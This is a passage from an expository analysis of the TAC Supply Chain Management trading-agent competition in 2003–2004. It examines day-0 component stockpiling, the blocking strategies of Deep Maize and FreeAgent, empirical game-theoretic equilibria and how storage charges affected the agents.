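The evidence that blocking reduced day-0 orders is stronger than the evidence about profit. Day-0 orders in the two heats of the second semifinal may have differed partly because of the line-ups, since PackaTAC kept little stock and played in the blocked heat. But in the final, TacTex, Botticelli and WhiteBear, all from the heat with the heaviest day-0 orders, played against RedAgent, PackaTAC and Deep Maize, and day-0 orders were again about a quarter of capacity. TacTex had become more cautious overnight, which would explain some of the low ordering, but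 it was only one of six agents.

Day-0 orders were less consistently related to profit. In the first semifinal, the heat with more day-0 orders was more profitable. Estelle and colleagues take this as a sign that Deep Maize's blocking, and not simply its presence, raised profits later on, because the heat in which it played without blocking did worse. But this compares only two heats, and the agents within each heat did not all play the same games. Pardoe and Stone partly attribute TacTex's sixth-place finish to its being the only agent in its group to play in all four low-demand games.

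Demand is the most serious complication. Estelle and colleagues plotted each game's average profit against its average number of customer requests per day, and fitted one line to the games with blocking and another to those without. Profits rose with demand in both groups, but the line for blocked games was flatter and crossed the other, so agents did better with blocking when demand was low and worse when it was highest.

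One would expect this if blocking works by preventing early purchases. In a weak market, the block keeps agents from buying parts for PCs that they would have to sell at a loss. In a strong market, the agents could have sold those PCs at good prices, so the block deprives them of cheap supplies and production time. The average effect therefore depends on how many games of each kind the sample contains. To account for this, Estelle and colleagues later adjusted their results for demand and ran controlled experiments.

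Network problems stopped Deep Maize from blocking in one game of its semifinal heat and two games of the final. The published averages for the heats agree with the pooled figures only if these three games count as unblocked, which makes 21 games with blocking and 30 without. These averages imply that agents earned about $12.5 million each in the three games, roughly three times the average for blocked games against the same opponents. Three games are too few to show that the field was better off without blocking, and they may simply have had high demand. However, the result is sensitive to them, since excluding them would increase the average loss in unblocked games from $4.02 million to $5.9 million.

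The effective sample is also smaller than 51 games. Each second-semifinal heat and the final had the same six agents in every game, so any peculiarity of a line-up affected all of its games. Only two line-ups faced the blocking request, and both included RedAgent, PackaTAC and Deep Maize itself.

### The final

The final consisted of 16 games on 13 August. The table gives the results, with figures from Kiekintveld and colleagues on when each agent bought its components and what it paid. Prices are multiples of the base price, averaged over the whole game.

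| Agent | Average profit ($M) | Bought on day 0 | Days 1–2 | Day 3 onwards | Components per game | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | 11.61 | 40.9% | 19.5% | 39.7% | 254,101 | 0.633 |
| Deep Maize | 9.47 | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.5% | 226,423 | 0.632 |
| TacTex | 5.02 | 33.0% | 0.8% | 66.3% | 80,396 | 0.641 |
| Botticelli | 3.33 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 213,340 | 0.575 |
| PackaTAC | −1.68 | 20.4% | 3.8% | 75.8% | 117,545 | 0.734 |
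| WhiteBear | −3.45 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53,571 | 0.500 |

Agents still bought many components early despite the blocking. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 104,000 day-0 components for RedAgent, 88,000 for Botticelli and 70,000 for Deep Maize. Deep Maize's figure is equivalent to about 4,400 units of each component from each supplier, well below the possible 14,000, evidently because rivals drawn before it had often taken much of the first month's output.

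TacTex fared badly under the block, partly because of a change its designers had made the night before. After the shortages in the semifinal, they had programmed the agent to order less on day 1 and to reject offers for parts it could not combine into PCs. In the final, the block left TacTex with fewer offers than usual. When it had an offer for CPUs but none for motherboards, it treated the motherboards as unobtainable and declined the CPUs as well. According to Pardoe and Stone, it could probably have bought the missing parts after the first day at somewhat higher prices.

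TacTex's normal buying method did not help at first. It took a few days to start and covered only the next 50 days, and suppliers had already sold their output for much of that period. TacTex ended up with about 80,000 components per game, fewer than any finalist except WhiteBear, but still came third.

Estelle and colleagues attribute RedAgent's success to its ability to adapt. They write that RedAgent and PackaTAC withstood blocking in the semifinal because they did not rely too heavily on day 0 and bought throughout the game. In the final, this description fits PackaTAC, which bought only a fifth of its components on day 0 but lost money. RedAgent, however, bought more on day 0 than any other finalist and had 60% of its components on order by the end of day 2. It differed from TacTex and Botticelli in having an immediate fallback. When it did not get enough on day 0, it bought large quantities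 on the next two days, even at an average of 0.82 times the base price. Deep Maize also had such a fallback, and it and RedAgent took the first two places.

The top three agents paid nearly the same average price for components, while Botticelli bought almost as many components as Deep Maize for about 9% less and finished fourth. Price alone therefore does not explain the ranking. Kiekintveld and colleagues conclude that it also matters when components arrive and what the agent does with them.

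RedAgent had a clearer advantage in selling. Pardoe and Stone cite the RedAgent team's finding that RedAgent bid on more customer requests than any other finalist and sold its PCs at significantly higher average prices. It seemed to bid higher and to be willing to keep PCs in stock when prices were low. TacTex planned its sales only a few days ahead, so it never held back finished PCs in the hope of a better price. RedAgent could wait because storage was free under the 2003 rules.

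## Testing whether stockpiling was rational

The tournament could not show whether stockpiling was a mistake, because the agents also differed in how they priced their PCs, ran their factories and bought parts later in the game. The Michigan team afterwards removed these differences by simulating games among copies of its own agent. The results of Estelle and colleagues imply that stockpiling was profitable for an individual agent as long as no more than three of its five rivals also did it. In equilibrium most agents stockpiled, and they lost an average of $9.59 million each per game. When one agent used blocking, the other five made a profit. Blocking was also profitable enough that a self-interested agent would often choose it.

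### Three versions of one agent

The team used three versions of Deep Maize that differed only in what they requested on day 0:

- The aggressive version (A) asks every supplier for large quantities of components.
- The baseline version (B) treats day 0 like any other day. It works out how much stock it needs to serve the demand it expects, adds a buffer, and requests what is missing.
- The blocking version (P, for preemptive) sends the enormous requests that Deep Maize used in the second semifinal and the final.

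All three versions share Deep Maize's methods for later buying, production and sales, so any consistent difference in their profits comes from day 0.

Six agents choosing among these strategies can form 28 profiles. Seven of these contain only A and B, and six contain exactly one blocker. The team simulated about 30 or more games for each profile and looked for equilibria in the table of estimated profits. Researchers call this approach empirical game-theoretic analysis because the payoffs come from simulated games rather than a formula. At about an hour per game, 30 games per profile take 840 hours, or 35 days of continuous play on one server.

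### Correcting for demand

Thirty games are a small sample when demand varies so much. Average daily requests have a standard deviation of 77.4, so the mean of 30 games is typically off by 77.4/√30, or about 14 requests. If each extra daily request added, say, $0.2 million to an agent's profit, a sample with mean demand 14 requests too high would overstate profit by $2.8 million. Halving that error would require four times as many games, or nearly five months of play.

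Estelle and colleagues instead corrected each sample for the demand it happened to contain. Customers' demand does not depend on what the agents do, so the team could simulate the demand process without playing the game. The 200,000 demand histories mentioned in the first section would have taken 22.8 years to collect from full games. The team used them to estimate the probability of each average demand level q. Demand-adjusted profit weights the expected profit at each level by that probability:

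demand-adjusted profit = ∫ E(profit | q) × p(q) dq

The team estimated E(profit | q) by fitting a straight line to the sampled games. With a straight line, the integral reduces to the height of the line at the mean demand of 196 requests a day:

demand-adjusted profit = average profit in the sample + slope × (196 − average demand in the sample)

If 30 games have an average demand of 182 and an average loss of $2 million, and the slope is $0.2 million per request, the adjusted figure is −2 + 0.2 × 14, or a profit of $0.8 million. The true relationship between demand and profit may not be a straight line, since profit might rise more slowly once the factories are full. Estelle and colleagues accept some bias from assuming a straight line in return for a smaller random error.

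They first applied the correction to the 2003 semifinals and final.

| Average profit per agent ($M) | Raw | Adjusted for demand |
|---|---|---|
| Games without blocking | −4.02 | −1.41 |
| Games with blocking | 3.97 | 5.20 |
| Difference | 7.99 | 6.61 |

Both averages rise because both groups of games had lower demand than usual. The advantage of the blocked games shrinks by about $1.4 million, so luck in demand explains only a small part of it. The correction cannot remove the effect of the line-ups. Only the simulations with identical agents do that.

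### Results without blocking

Each additional aggressive agent in a profile reduced the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average, and the relationship was close to linear. If an agent gained by switching from B to A, its five rivals must together have lost more than $20.9 million.

The only equilibrium in pure strategies had four aggressive agents and two baseline agents, which is enough to work out which strategy was better against any number of aggressive rivals. If A had been better against five aggressive rivals, six aggressive agents would also have been an equilibrium. If A had been better against one aggressive rival but not against two, two aggressive agents and four baseline agents would have been an equilibrium. The same reasoning for the other profiles gives the second row of the table below. The third row gives the equivalent for a prisoner's dilemma in which A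 is the selfish choice.

| Aggressive rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice in the estimated game | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| Better choice in a prisoner's dilemma | A | A | A | A | A | A |

The estimated game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all six agents choose at random with the same probabilities. Each plays the aggressive strategy, A, with probability 0.82 and loses $9.59 million on average. All six play A in about 30% of these games.

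An agent in this equilibrium faces at least four aggressive rivals in about 78% of games, and in those games it would do better with B. A and B earn the same on average, since otherwise an agent would not be willing to randomise between them. A's advantage in the other 22% of games must therefore be about three and a half times as large as its disadvantage in the 78%. The equilibrium contains so much stockpiling because an agent loses fairly little by stockpiling when many rivals do, compared with what it loses by not stockpiling when fewer do.

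These figures also give a rough estimate of what stockpiling cost the field. The equilibrium has 4.92 aggressive agents on average and a combined loss of about $57.5 million. If each aggressive agent lowers the combined profit by $20.9 million, six baseline agents would have earned about $7.5 million each, and six aggressive agents would have lost about $13 million each. In the tournament heat where everyone stockpiled, the six agents lost somewhat more, an average of $17.51 million each, but they were different programs and that figure is not adjusted for demand.

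### Comparison with the prisoner's dilemma

The two-firm example in the first section is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by ordering early whatever the other does. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, traces the difficulty of managing fisheries, rangelands and watersheds to the same structure. The supply-chain game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that an agent gains by stockpiling when the others are baseline agents, but when most agents stockpile, they all earn less than if none had.

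In the estimated game, stockpiling stops being the better choice once four rivals are doing it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the selfish choice is better whatever the others do, so everybody makes it. Estelle and colleagues do not break down the reasons, but two are likely. Four stockpiles contain enough parts to depress PC prices in many games, so a fifth adds PCs that sell for little, while a baseline agent can buy less when demand is weak. The fifth stockpiler also competes with four others in the suppliers' draw, and its parts may arrive months late.

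The game is therefore closer to deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only some of the firms that want to enter. Before the tournament, McMillen had wondered whether an agent might do better by doing the opposite of the majority, as seemed to be the case in TAC's travel game. This was true in these simulations, except that when exactly three of an agent's five rivals stockpiled, the agent still did better by stockpiling too.

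An equilibrium with four stockpilers and two baseline agents is also hard for real teams to reach, since nothing determines which two should not stockpile. A team in Acapulco had to prepare its agent before it knew exactly how the others would play. If all six teams judged that stockpiling was usually better, all six could end up stockpiling, as in the semifinal heat, even though any one of them might then have done better by not stockpiling.

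### Results with one blocker

When the sixth agent played P, the number of aggressive agents among the other five no longer had a significant effect on total profit. The raw difference between the average profits of aggressive and baseline agents fell from around $10 million to around $1 million. The variance in profits across agents was about ten times larger when no agent played P.

Estelle and colleagues also calculated how much an agent could gain by choosing well between A and B. They assumed that all the agents play A with the same probability, and found the most that one of them could gain, at any such probability, by switching to its best reply. This maximum was $10.6 million without a blocker and $0.97 million with one. In each game, every mixture of A and B shared by all the agents is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is at least that game's maximum. Choosing whether to stockpile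 could be one of an agent's most important decisions in the unblocked game, but it hardly mattered in the blocked one.

This table gives the symmetric mixed-strategy equilibria. Wellman, in *Exploring Trading Strategy Spaces*, a set of lecture slides, lists the probabilities and payoffs together.

| Game | Plays A | Plays B | Plays P | Average profit ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 0.82 | 0.18 | – | −9.59 |
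| One blocker, first equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 5.92 |
| One blocker, second equilibrium | 0.99 | 0.01 | – | 7.01 |
| Every agent may block | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 5.78 |

Estelle and colleagues give one of the probabilities as 0.03, while Wellman gives it as 0.3. Wellman also gives 0.7 for the baseline strategy, and the two probabilities must add up to 1, so 0.3 is more likely to be right and 0.03 may be a misprint. The conclusion is the same either way, because with a blocker present, an agent under any mixture of A and B earns at most $0.97 million less than it would with its best reply.

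The blocked game's three pure equilibria, with zero, two and four aggressive agents among the five, are another reason not to attach much meaning to the exact probabilities. For all three to be stable, B must do better than A against zero, two or four aggressive rivals, and A must do better against one or three. This alternating pattern has no apparent economic reason and looks like what random error would produce if A and B earned almost the same. Estelle and colleagues also report that the differences were much less statistically significant than in the unblocked game.

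The improvement in profit is much larger than this uncertainty. Each of the other five agents went from an equilibrium loss of $9.59 million to a profit of $5.92 million or $7.01 million, a gain of at least $15.5 million. That is close to the rough estimate of $7.5 million for a game in which nobody stockpiles, so one blocker seems to have restored most of the profit lost to stockpiling.

### How obstruction raised the rivals' profits

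Deep Maize's designers meant the blocking request to stop other agents from getting what they asked for. The request affected every agent that a supplier drew after Deep Maize, so each of them lost its own early order but also avoided the effects of the others' early orders. If the request had stopped only one agent, that agent would probably have suffered, because its rivals would still have had their cheap parts.

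This exchange was favourable because, in the equilibrium without a blocker, an agent earns the same on average from A as from B, so losing the chance to play A does not reduce its average profit. It benefits a great deal when its rivals lose that chance too, because their stockpiles pushed PC prices down. An agent could not obtain this benefit by switching from A to B on its own, since its rivals would still have their stockpiles.

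The block tied up the suppliers' capacity for only one day, so agents could still buy parts later, after seeing some demand. Smaller early orders also made the draw less important, which probably explains why profits became more even.

A fishing quota has a similar effect. Each boat would like to catch more, but a limit on all the boats can leave each better off. A regulator imposes a quota for the common good, but Deep Maize blocked its rivals to win.

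### When every agent can block

The experiment assigned one agent to block, so it could not show whether an agent would want that role. Estelle and colleagues therefore let all six choose among A, B and P. They found four pure equilibria, each with one to three blockers, and a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent blocks with probability 0.58. At least one agent then blocks in more than 99% of games, and the average profit is $5.78 million.

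The field of four stockpilers and two baseline agents is stable without blocking, but not once blocking is possible. Neither stockpilers nor baseline agents gain by switching to the other's strategy, so at least one of the two types must gain by switching to blocking. No pure equilibrium has four or more blockers. Extra blockers probably add little, since one large request can fill a supplier's order book for the day, and each blocker damages its reputation by refusing the full order.

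Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, summarise the earlier findings by calling aggressive early buying "a rational strategy despite the potential for negative profits". That fairly describes the choice between stockpiling and normal buying, at least when fewer than four rivals stockpile. It is less accurate for a team that has thought of blocking, because such a team could do better than join the stockpilers. In equilibrium, agents that could block stockpiled only 23% of the time.

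### Limits of the experiments

A simulation usually only approximates the situation a researcher wants to study, but this was not a problem here because the tournament was itself a simulation with exactly specified rules. The estimated game still differs from the real one in two ways that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) describe in their survey of the method, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. It includes only some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs have sampling error.

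All the strategies in these experiments were versions of Deep Maize, which its designers built to buy steadily and respond to demand. Even its aggressive version therefore had a good way to get parts when a block defeated its day-0 requests. Some tournament agents had no such fallback: WhiteBear bought nothing after day 0, and TacTex struggled in the final when blocking left it with mismatched offers. The simulations may therefore understate how much a block hurt agents that depended on day 0. But the final included agents from six different teams, and their average profit was still positive. This gives some support from outside the Deep Maize family to the finding that blocking helps the field on average, but much less to the finding that it makes A and B nearly equal.

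The choice between A and B also left out decisions that real teams made. Teams chose many different quantities, while an agent in the model stockpiled either a fixed large quantity or nothing. In the second seeding round, according to a dossier that Wellman reproduces, HarTAC asked each supplier for 15,000 units of each component, with 4,000 due by day 10, 3,000 by day 20 and 8,000 by day 30. TacTex reduced its orders after seeing the first customer requests. An agent could also have responded to a block by repeating its requests the next day. Any of these options might do better than A, B or P against the strategies in the reported equilibria, in which case those equilibria would not be stable in the full game. The four-and-two equilibrium disappeared in this way when the team added P to the experiments.

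The number of profiles to simulate grows quickly as order sizes are added. Six possible order sizes for six agents give 462 profiles. When the Michigan team later studied storage costs with that many order sizes, it ran 2,670 games over six months and covered only about a tenth of the profiles.

The effect of sampling error on an equilibrium is limited. If every estimated payoff is within δ of its true value, the estimates can understate the payoff from switching strategies by at most δ and overstate the payoff from staying by at most δ. An equilibrium of the estimated game is therefore a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the real one, meaning that no agent can gain more than 2δ by switching. If the payoffs were accurate to within $1 million, for example, no agent in a reported equilibrium could gain more than $2 million by changing to another of the simulated strategies.

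An error of that size would matter little for the main result, a swing of more than $15 million in equilibrium profit. It would make the comparison of A and B with a blocker present meaningless, because the difference is below $1 million. The boundary between three and four aggressive rivals is less certain than the main result but more certain than that comparison. The general pattern, in which stockpiling becomes less profitable as more agents do it, is easier to trust than the exact number of rivals at which it stops being profitable.

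### Later development of the method

Other researchers had estimated games by simulation before the Michigan team did. The earliest published example that Wellman and colleagues know of is a 2001 dissertation by William Walsh, who simulated bidding strategies in an auction that formed supply chains. In a 2002 paper, Walsh and colleagues at IBM argued explicitly for analysing equilibria of games estimated in this way. Researchers came to apply the method regularly to the Trading Agent Competition because its agents came from teams with very different approaches.

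Researchers soon began to include agents from different teams. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman studied agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments. They point out that an agent's success depends on which opponents it meets, and a tournament shows only one path through the possible combinations. Their study avoided the problem of using variants of a single agent, but the rules had changed since 2003, so it could not settle how other teams' programs would have fared in the original game.

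Another approach was to reduce the number of profiles. In TAC's eight-agent travel game, the Michigan team wanted to compare 31 settings of its own agent, which gave 49 million profiles. The team assumed that the agents acted in pairs, with both members using the same setting, which cut the number to 46,376. The slides report samples for 1,429 of these. The shortcut loses some detail, but in tests on smaller invented games, the team found that equilibria of the reduced game tended to be fairly stable in the full one.

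Statisticians and computer scientists have also studied how far one can trust an equilibrium estimated from samples. Areyan Viqueira (2021), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, strengthened earlier guarantees on the accuracy of such estimates and tested algorithms that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that their error stays within a chosen limit with a chosen probability. These guarantees cover only the strategies included in the simulation.

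The largest change has been to let a program search for new strategies. In 2006, Phelps and colleagues used a genetic search to find an auction strategy that performed well against an estimated equilibrium. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind introduced a more general procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which the survey describes as one of the most popular forms of the method today. PSRO starts with a few strategies, estimates their payoffs and solves the resulting game. It then uses a learning algorithm to look for a strategy that does well against that solution, adds that strategy to the game and repeats, ideally until the search finds nothing better.

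The Michigan team had to invent the blocking strategy, P, before it could learn that the equilibrium between A and B was unstable. A search procedure might have found a blocking strategy without the team's help, and perhaps other strategies that no team tried. The search would have needed a much faster simulator, because learning algorithms often require thousands of practice games and each game of TAC SCM took about an hour.

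## The 2004 rule changes and why stockpiling survived them

For 2004 the organisers changed how suppliers set prices, divided the customer market into segments and began charging agents for storage. Agents kept ordering huge quantities on day 0. After the qualifying round the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold, yet Kiekintveld and colleagues found that day-0 orders in games without blocking were still 14% higher than in 2003. The charge depended on how long parts stayed in the warehouse, so an agent could order everything on day 0 and limit its storage charges by spreading out the deliveries. In the final, the agent FreeAgent used a new kind of blocking request and won.

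### What the organisers changed

The designers had wanted teams to work on scheduling a factory, bidding for customers' orders and adjusting stock as information came in. Stockpiling left agents with less of this work. Kiekintveld and colleagues write that the organisers meant the new rules to reduce the incentive to buy on day 0.

*Designing and Evaluating an Adaptive Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management Applications*, by He, Rogers and colleagues, describes how the 2004 rules affected their University of Southampton agent, SouthamptonSCM. A supplier's price still rose as its free capacity fell, but it now also rose with the quantity requested, which had not affected the price in 2003.

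For example, suppose a supplier subtracts the requested quantity from its free capacity and then applies the 2003 formula. On day 0, an agent asks for a component with a base price of 1,000, due in 30 days. The supplier's nominal output is 15,000 units.

| Quantity requested | Price in 2003 | Price under the supposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 500 | 550 |
| 7,500 | 500 | 750 |
| 15,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

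The assumed pricing rule gives an average close to what SouthamptonSCM paid. On day 0 the agent asked for batches of 2,000, 2,000, 2,500, 3,500 and 5,000 units, due on days 10, 25, 40, 70 and 110. If suppliers priced each batch separately under this rule, the average would be 0.57 times the base price. In the final, the agent paid an average of 0.58 times the base price for its CPUs, about four-fifths of which it ordered on day 0.

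Such a rule makes a large order expensive if it is due soon. The 2,000 units due on day 10 would cost 0.70 times the base price, while the 5,000 due on day 110 would cost only 0.55, because the supplier has much more time to make them. An agent could therefore still order on day 0 and avoid most of the increase by asking for later delivery.

The organisers also split the customer market into segments. *Designing a Successful Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management* (He, Rogers and colleagues) describes these, as they stood in the 2005 rules, as low-, mid- and high-range PCs, and demand in each followed its own random walk. A stockpiler then had to guess which PCs customers would want as well as how many, but independent changes in the segments partly cancel out in total demand. If each of three equal segments followed the 2003 demand process at a third of its scale, the standard deviation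 of average daily requests would fall from 77 to about 45. Because PCs in different segments share many components, a large early order for those components might have become safer.

The storage charge was the most direct response to stockpiling. From 2004, an agent paid a yearly percentage on the components and finished PCs it held.

### The increase during the tournament

The qualifying round was due to begin on 7 June 2004 and the finals to run from 20 to 22 July, according to Kiekintveld and Reeves's *Trading Agent Competition Demo* (2004). Qualifying lasted two weeks, and day-0 orders stayed very high throughout. The organisers then multiplied the storage charge by five for the remaining rounds. The average setting after the increase was 100% a year, which implies about 20% during qualifying.

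Day-0 orders rose 14% over 2003, but they might have risen further under the old rules. Teams discovered stockpiling during the 2003 competition, some of them late, whereas in 2004 they could plan for it from the start. Separating the effect of the charge from that of experience requires simulations in which only the charge changes, which the Michigan team later ran.

The Southampton team had considered the storage charge when designing its agent. They report that in practice games a fairly big order on day 0 remained profitable despite the charge, because prices were so low. They tried to limit the risk by ordering only what the agent would need in a low-demand game, but their estimate of that need was not very cautious. If the agent sent its five requests for every component to every supplier, as their wording suggests, it asked for enough parts to build 60,000 PCs, while an equal share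 of the lowest possible demand would be about 31,000.

The team also ran experiments in which three versions of its agent played against dummy agents supplied by the organisers. The three versions bought parts the same way on day 0 but priced PCs differently, while the dummies bought parts only after winning a customer's order. The dummies did much worse, partly because they often delivered late and paid penalties. Day-0 buying explains the gap, according to He and colleagues, although the dummies also set prices by a cruder method. When the team raised the number of day-0 buyers from three to four and then five, all the agents did worse. Suppliers delivered late, and in some games a factory stood idle for about 20 days. The conflict between individual and collective interest therefore remained after the rule changes.

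### What the storage charge fell on

The storage charge was probably weak because it applied to stock held, not to orders placed. An agent that orders a disk on day 0 for delivery on day 110 pays nothing for storage until day 110, and it pays the same storage charge as an agent that orders the disk on day 80 for the same delivery date. The charge therefore discouraged early delivery but not the early ordering that stockpiling in TAC SCM consisted of.

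In the 2004 final, UMTac-04 bought all its CPUs on the first two days and paid an average of 0.56 times the base price. Botticelli bought all its CPUs later and paid 0.74 times the base price. On a CPU with a base price of 1,000, buying early therefore saved about 180. Suppose that storage is charged on the base price and that a 220-day game counts as a year. At 20% a year, storing the CPU costs 0.91 a day, and the charge would take 198 days to use up the saving. At 100%, storage costs 4.55 a day and would use up the saving in 40 days.

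If SouthamptonSCM used up each of its first four batches (10,000 units in all) evenly before the next arrived, the average unit would wait about 14 days in the warehouse and cost 63 to store. If all 10,000 units arrived on day 10 and the agent used them at the same rate, the average wait would be 45 days and the cost 206. That is more than the 180 saved by ordering early, whereas delivery in instalments would preserve about two-thirds of the saving, even after the fivefold increase.

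Kiekintveld and colleagues give figures for the final that can be used to test this reasoning. The percentages in the table show when each agent sent the requests that led to its orders, whether on day 0, on day 1, or later.

| Agent | CPUs, day 0 / day 1 / later (%) | Other parts, day 0 / day 1 / later (%) | Average delivery day | Average daily inventory | Storage cost ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
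| FreeAgent | 61 / 5 / 34 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 95 | 30,677 | 7.14 |
| Mr.UMBC | 57 / 16 / 27 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 85 | 48,877 | 8.39 |
| UMTac-04 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 39 / 60 / 1 | 94 | 41,975 | 8.97 |
| Botticelli | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 160 | 1,317 | 0.39 |
| Deep Maize | 90 / 1 / 9 | 46 / 2 / 52 | 88 | 31,026 | 9.59 |
| SouthamptonSCM | 81 / 0 / 19 | 54 / 38 / 7 | 69 | 67,147 | 11.34 |

UMTac-04 ordered almost everything in the first two days, while FreeAgent ordered 95% of its non-CPU parts later. Yet their average component arrival dates were only a day apart, on days 94 and 95. They sold similar numbers of PCs, and UMTac-04 paid only $1.8 million more for storage.

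UMTac-04 saved more by buying early than it spent on storage. CPUs make up about half the cost of a PC's components, so at Botticelli's average prices UMTac-04's parts would have cost roughly $16 million more, while its entire storage bill was $8.97 million. The comparison probably understates the saving, because Botticelli bought far fewer parts, and an agent buying as many as UMTac-04 later in the game would have used up more of the suppliers' free capacity.

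Storage cost the most for agents whose parts arrived early and lay unused. SouthamptonSCM had the earliest deliveries, the largest inventory and the highest bill. Deep Maize held about as many items as FreeAgent but paid 34% more for storage, which makes sense if the charge was based on value, since Deep Maize had a large surplus of CPUs. Without storage costs, Deep Maize and SouthamptonSCM would have made a profit in the final. The charge penalised bad stockpiles, but the agents had placed most of those orders before the cost became apparent.

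### FreeAgent's blocking request

Deep Maize's 2003 block had depended on a cheap partial delivery, which the new price rule made very expensive. A partial delivery uses all the capacity available before the due date, so under the supposed formula the supplier charges close to the full base price. A blocker could either pay that price or refuse the offer and buy its parts later with a damaged reputation.

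FreeAgent accepted the second risk, but only for motherboards, memory and disks, where it used its day-0 requests to block rivals. Like most of those rivals, it bought CPUs at low prices on day 0, getting 61% of its CPUs that way. CPUs were the most expensive components, so a discount on them was worth the most. The two CPU suppliers made nothing else, so refusing offers from the other six suppliers should not have hurt FreeAgent's reputation with the CPU suppliers.

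The tactic still raised FreeAgent's costs. FreeAgent paid an average of 0.88 times the base price for non-CPU parts, while no other finalist paid more than 0.71. Deep Maize also bought many of these parts during the rest of the game but paid only 0.65, so low priority probably doesn't fully explain FreeAgent's higher price. Kiekintveld and colleagues suggest that FreeAgent bought these parts with little regard for price, partly to make up for what it had not bought on day 0.

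Mr.UMBC also sent large blocking requests for some non-CPU parts, but it placed them low on its list, and Kiekintveld and colleagues think the requests probably had no effect.

Zhang (2005), in *Negotiation Mechanism for TAC SCM Component Market*, argues that the organisers were wrong to keep adjusting the price formula. He thought agents could corner the market for a component, usually a cheap one, because a supplier's output followed a random walk regardless of demand or price. He proposed that suppliers raise their output when their average price exceeds 75% of the base price. With his settings, a supplier whose average price equalled the base price would add 12.5 units to a daily output of 500. Changes this gradual could relieve a long shortage but could hardly defeat a one-day block. His supplier model also gave priority to smaller requests and to agents with better reputations, which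 addresses blocking much more directly.

### How the rivals coped

As in 2003, an agent could recover from a block by repeating its requests the next day. Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 did this after FreeAgent blocked them. UMTac-04 requested 60% of its non-CPU parts on day 1 and paid 0.61 times the base price on average, less than any other finalist. Mr.UMBC bought 47% of its non-CPU parts that way. Kiekintveld and colleagues judge that both agents ended up in much the same position as if they had bought everything on day 0 as planned.

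SouthamptonSCM also made large day-1 purchases, but it came last in the final after finishing third in the seeding round and winning its semifinal. It bought 38% of its non-CPU parts on day 1, but its early orders for different components were badly out of proportion and it did not correct them later. At the end of an average game it had 13,651 unused CPUs and 43,922 other unused parts. For the poor final, He and colleagues blame rivals' huge day-0 requests, which sometimes delayed SouthamptonSCM's deliveries until around day 70. They say several agents sent such requests, whereas Kiekintveld and colleagues regard only FreeAgent's as effective.

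Deep Maize had no large backup order ready for day 1. It bought 90% of its CPUs on day 0 and then looked for the remaining parts in small quantities over the rest of the game. Building PCs takes one CPU for every three other parts, a ratio of 0.33, but Deep Maize's ratio was 0.40. It finished with 12,153 unused CPUs, more than a quarter of those it had bought, and paid $2.49 million in penalties. Its designers concluded that it had probably been too selective about price. Paying more for a missing motherboard can be worthwhile if a CPU would otherwise be worthless.

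Botticelli sent large requests on day 0 but accepted none of the offers. It then waited so long to buy that its average component arrived on day 160, and it sold only 17,290 PCs per game. By the time it started selling in volume, competition was strong and little of the game remained. Its small stock protected it from heavy storage costs, and it finished with a small profit, ahead of two agents that had bought early and could not use the components they had.

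### Selling prices and the final ranking

The final consisted of 14 games. Prices in the table are multiples of the base price.

| Agent | Average profit ($M) | CPU price | Price of other parts | PCs sold per game | PC selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | 10.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 54,660 | 0.90 |
| Mr.UMBC | 8.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 56,748 | 0.83 |
| UMTac-04 | 6.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 56,341 | 0.74 |
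| Botticelli | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 17,290 | 0.81 |
| Deep Maize | −5.12 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 33,166 | 0.92 |
| SouthamptonSCM | −10.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 41,798 | 0.85 |

The top three agents sold almost the same number of PCs and won about a third of their bids, so Kiekintveld and colleagues call selling prices the decisive difference between them. FreeAgent needed its high prices to pay for its expensive parts. It spent $13.7 million more on components than UMTac-04 and earned $15.5 million more from customers. At UMTac-04's average selling price, FreeAgent's revenue would have been about $81 million, almost exactly what it paid for components, and storage costs would have pushed it into a loss.

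Storage costs were also important to the ranking. FreeAgent's margin between revenue and component costs was only $0.5 million higher than Mr.UMBC's, but it spent $1.25 million less on storage. FreeAgent bought its non-CPU parts in many small orders over the game, so they arrived more evenly.

High selling prices alone did not make an agent profitable. Deep Maize had the highest average price, but it won only 27% of its bids and lacked the parts to sell more.

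To find out what separated the agents, Kiekintveld and colleagues treated each PC model on each day as a separate market. The simulation day, customer demand, the number of bids per PC, and manufacturers' stock of finished PCs together accounted for 65% of the variation in average selling price. That stock alone accounted for 44%, and demand alone for 13%. FreeAgent made its sales in markets where manufacturers held an average of 588 finished PCs and customers wanted 160 that day. The averages for UMTac-04's sales were 933 and 143.

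FreeAgent's block may have helped create such favourable markets by leaving Deep Maize and SouthamptonSCM without matching parts. The manufacturers left almost 40% of customer demand unmet, although some of that was unavoidable while they waited for their first components. Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 also faced less competition, and they paid less for parts than FreeAgent did. Because the same six agents played all 14 games, the results cannot show how much FreeAgent gained from blocking and how much from choosing its customers well.

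## Testing whether any storage cost would have worked

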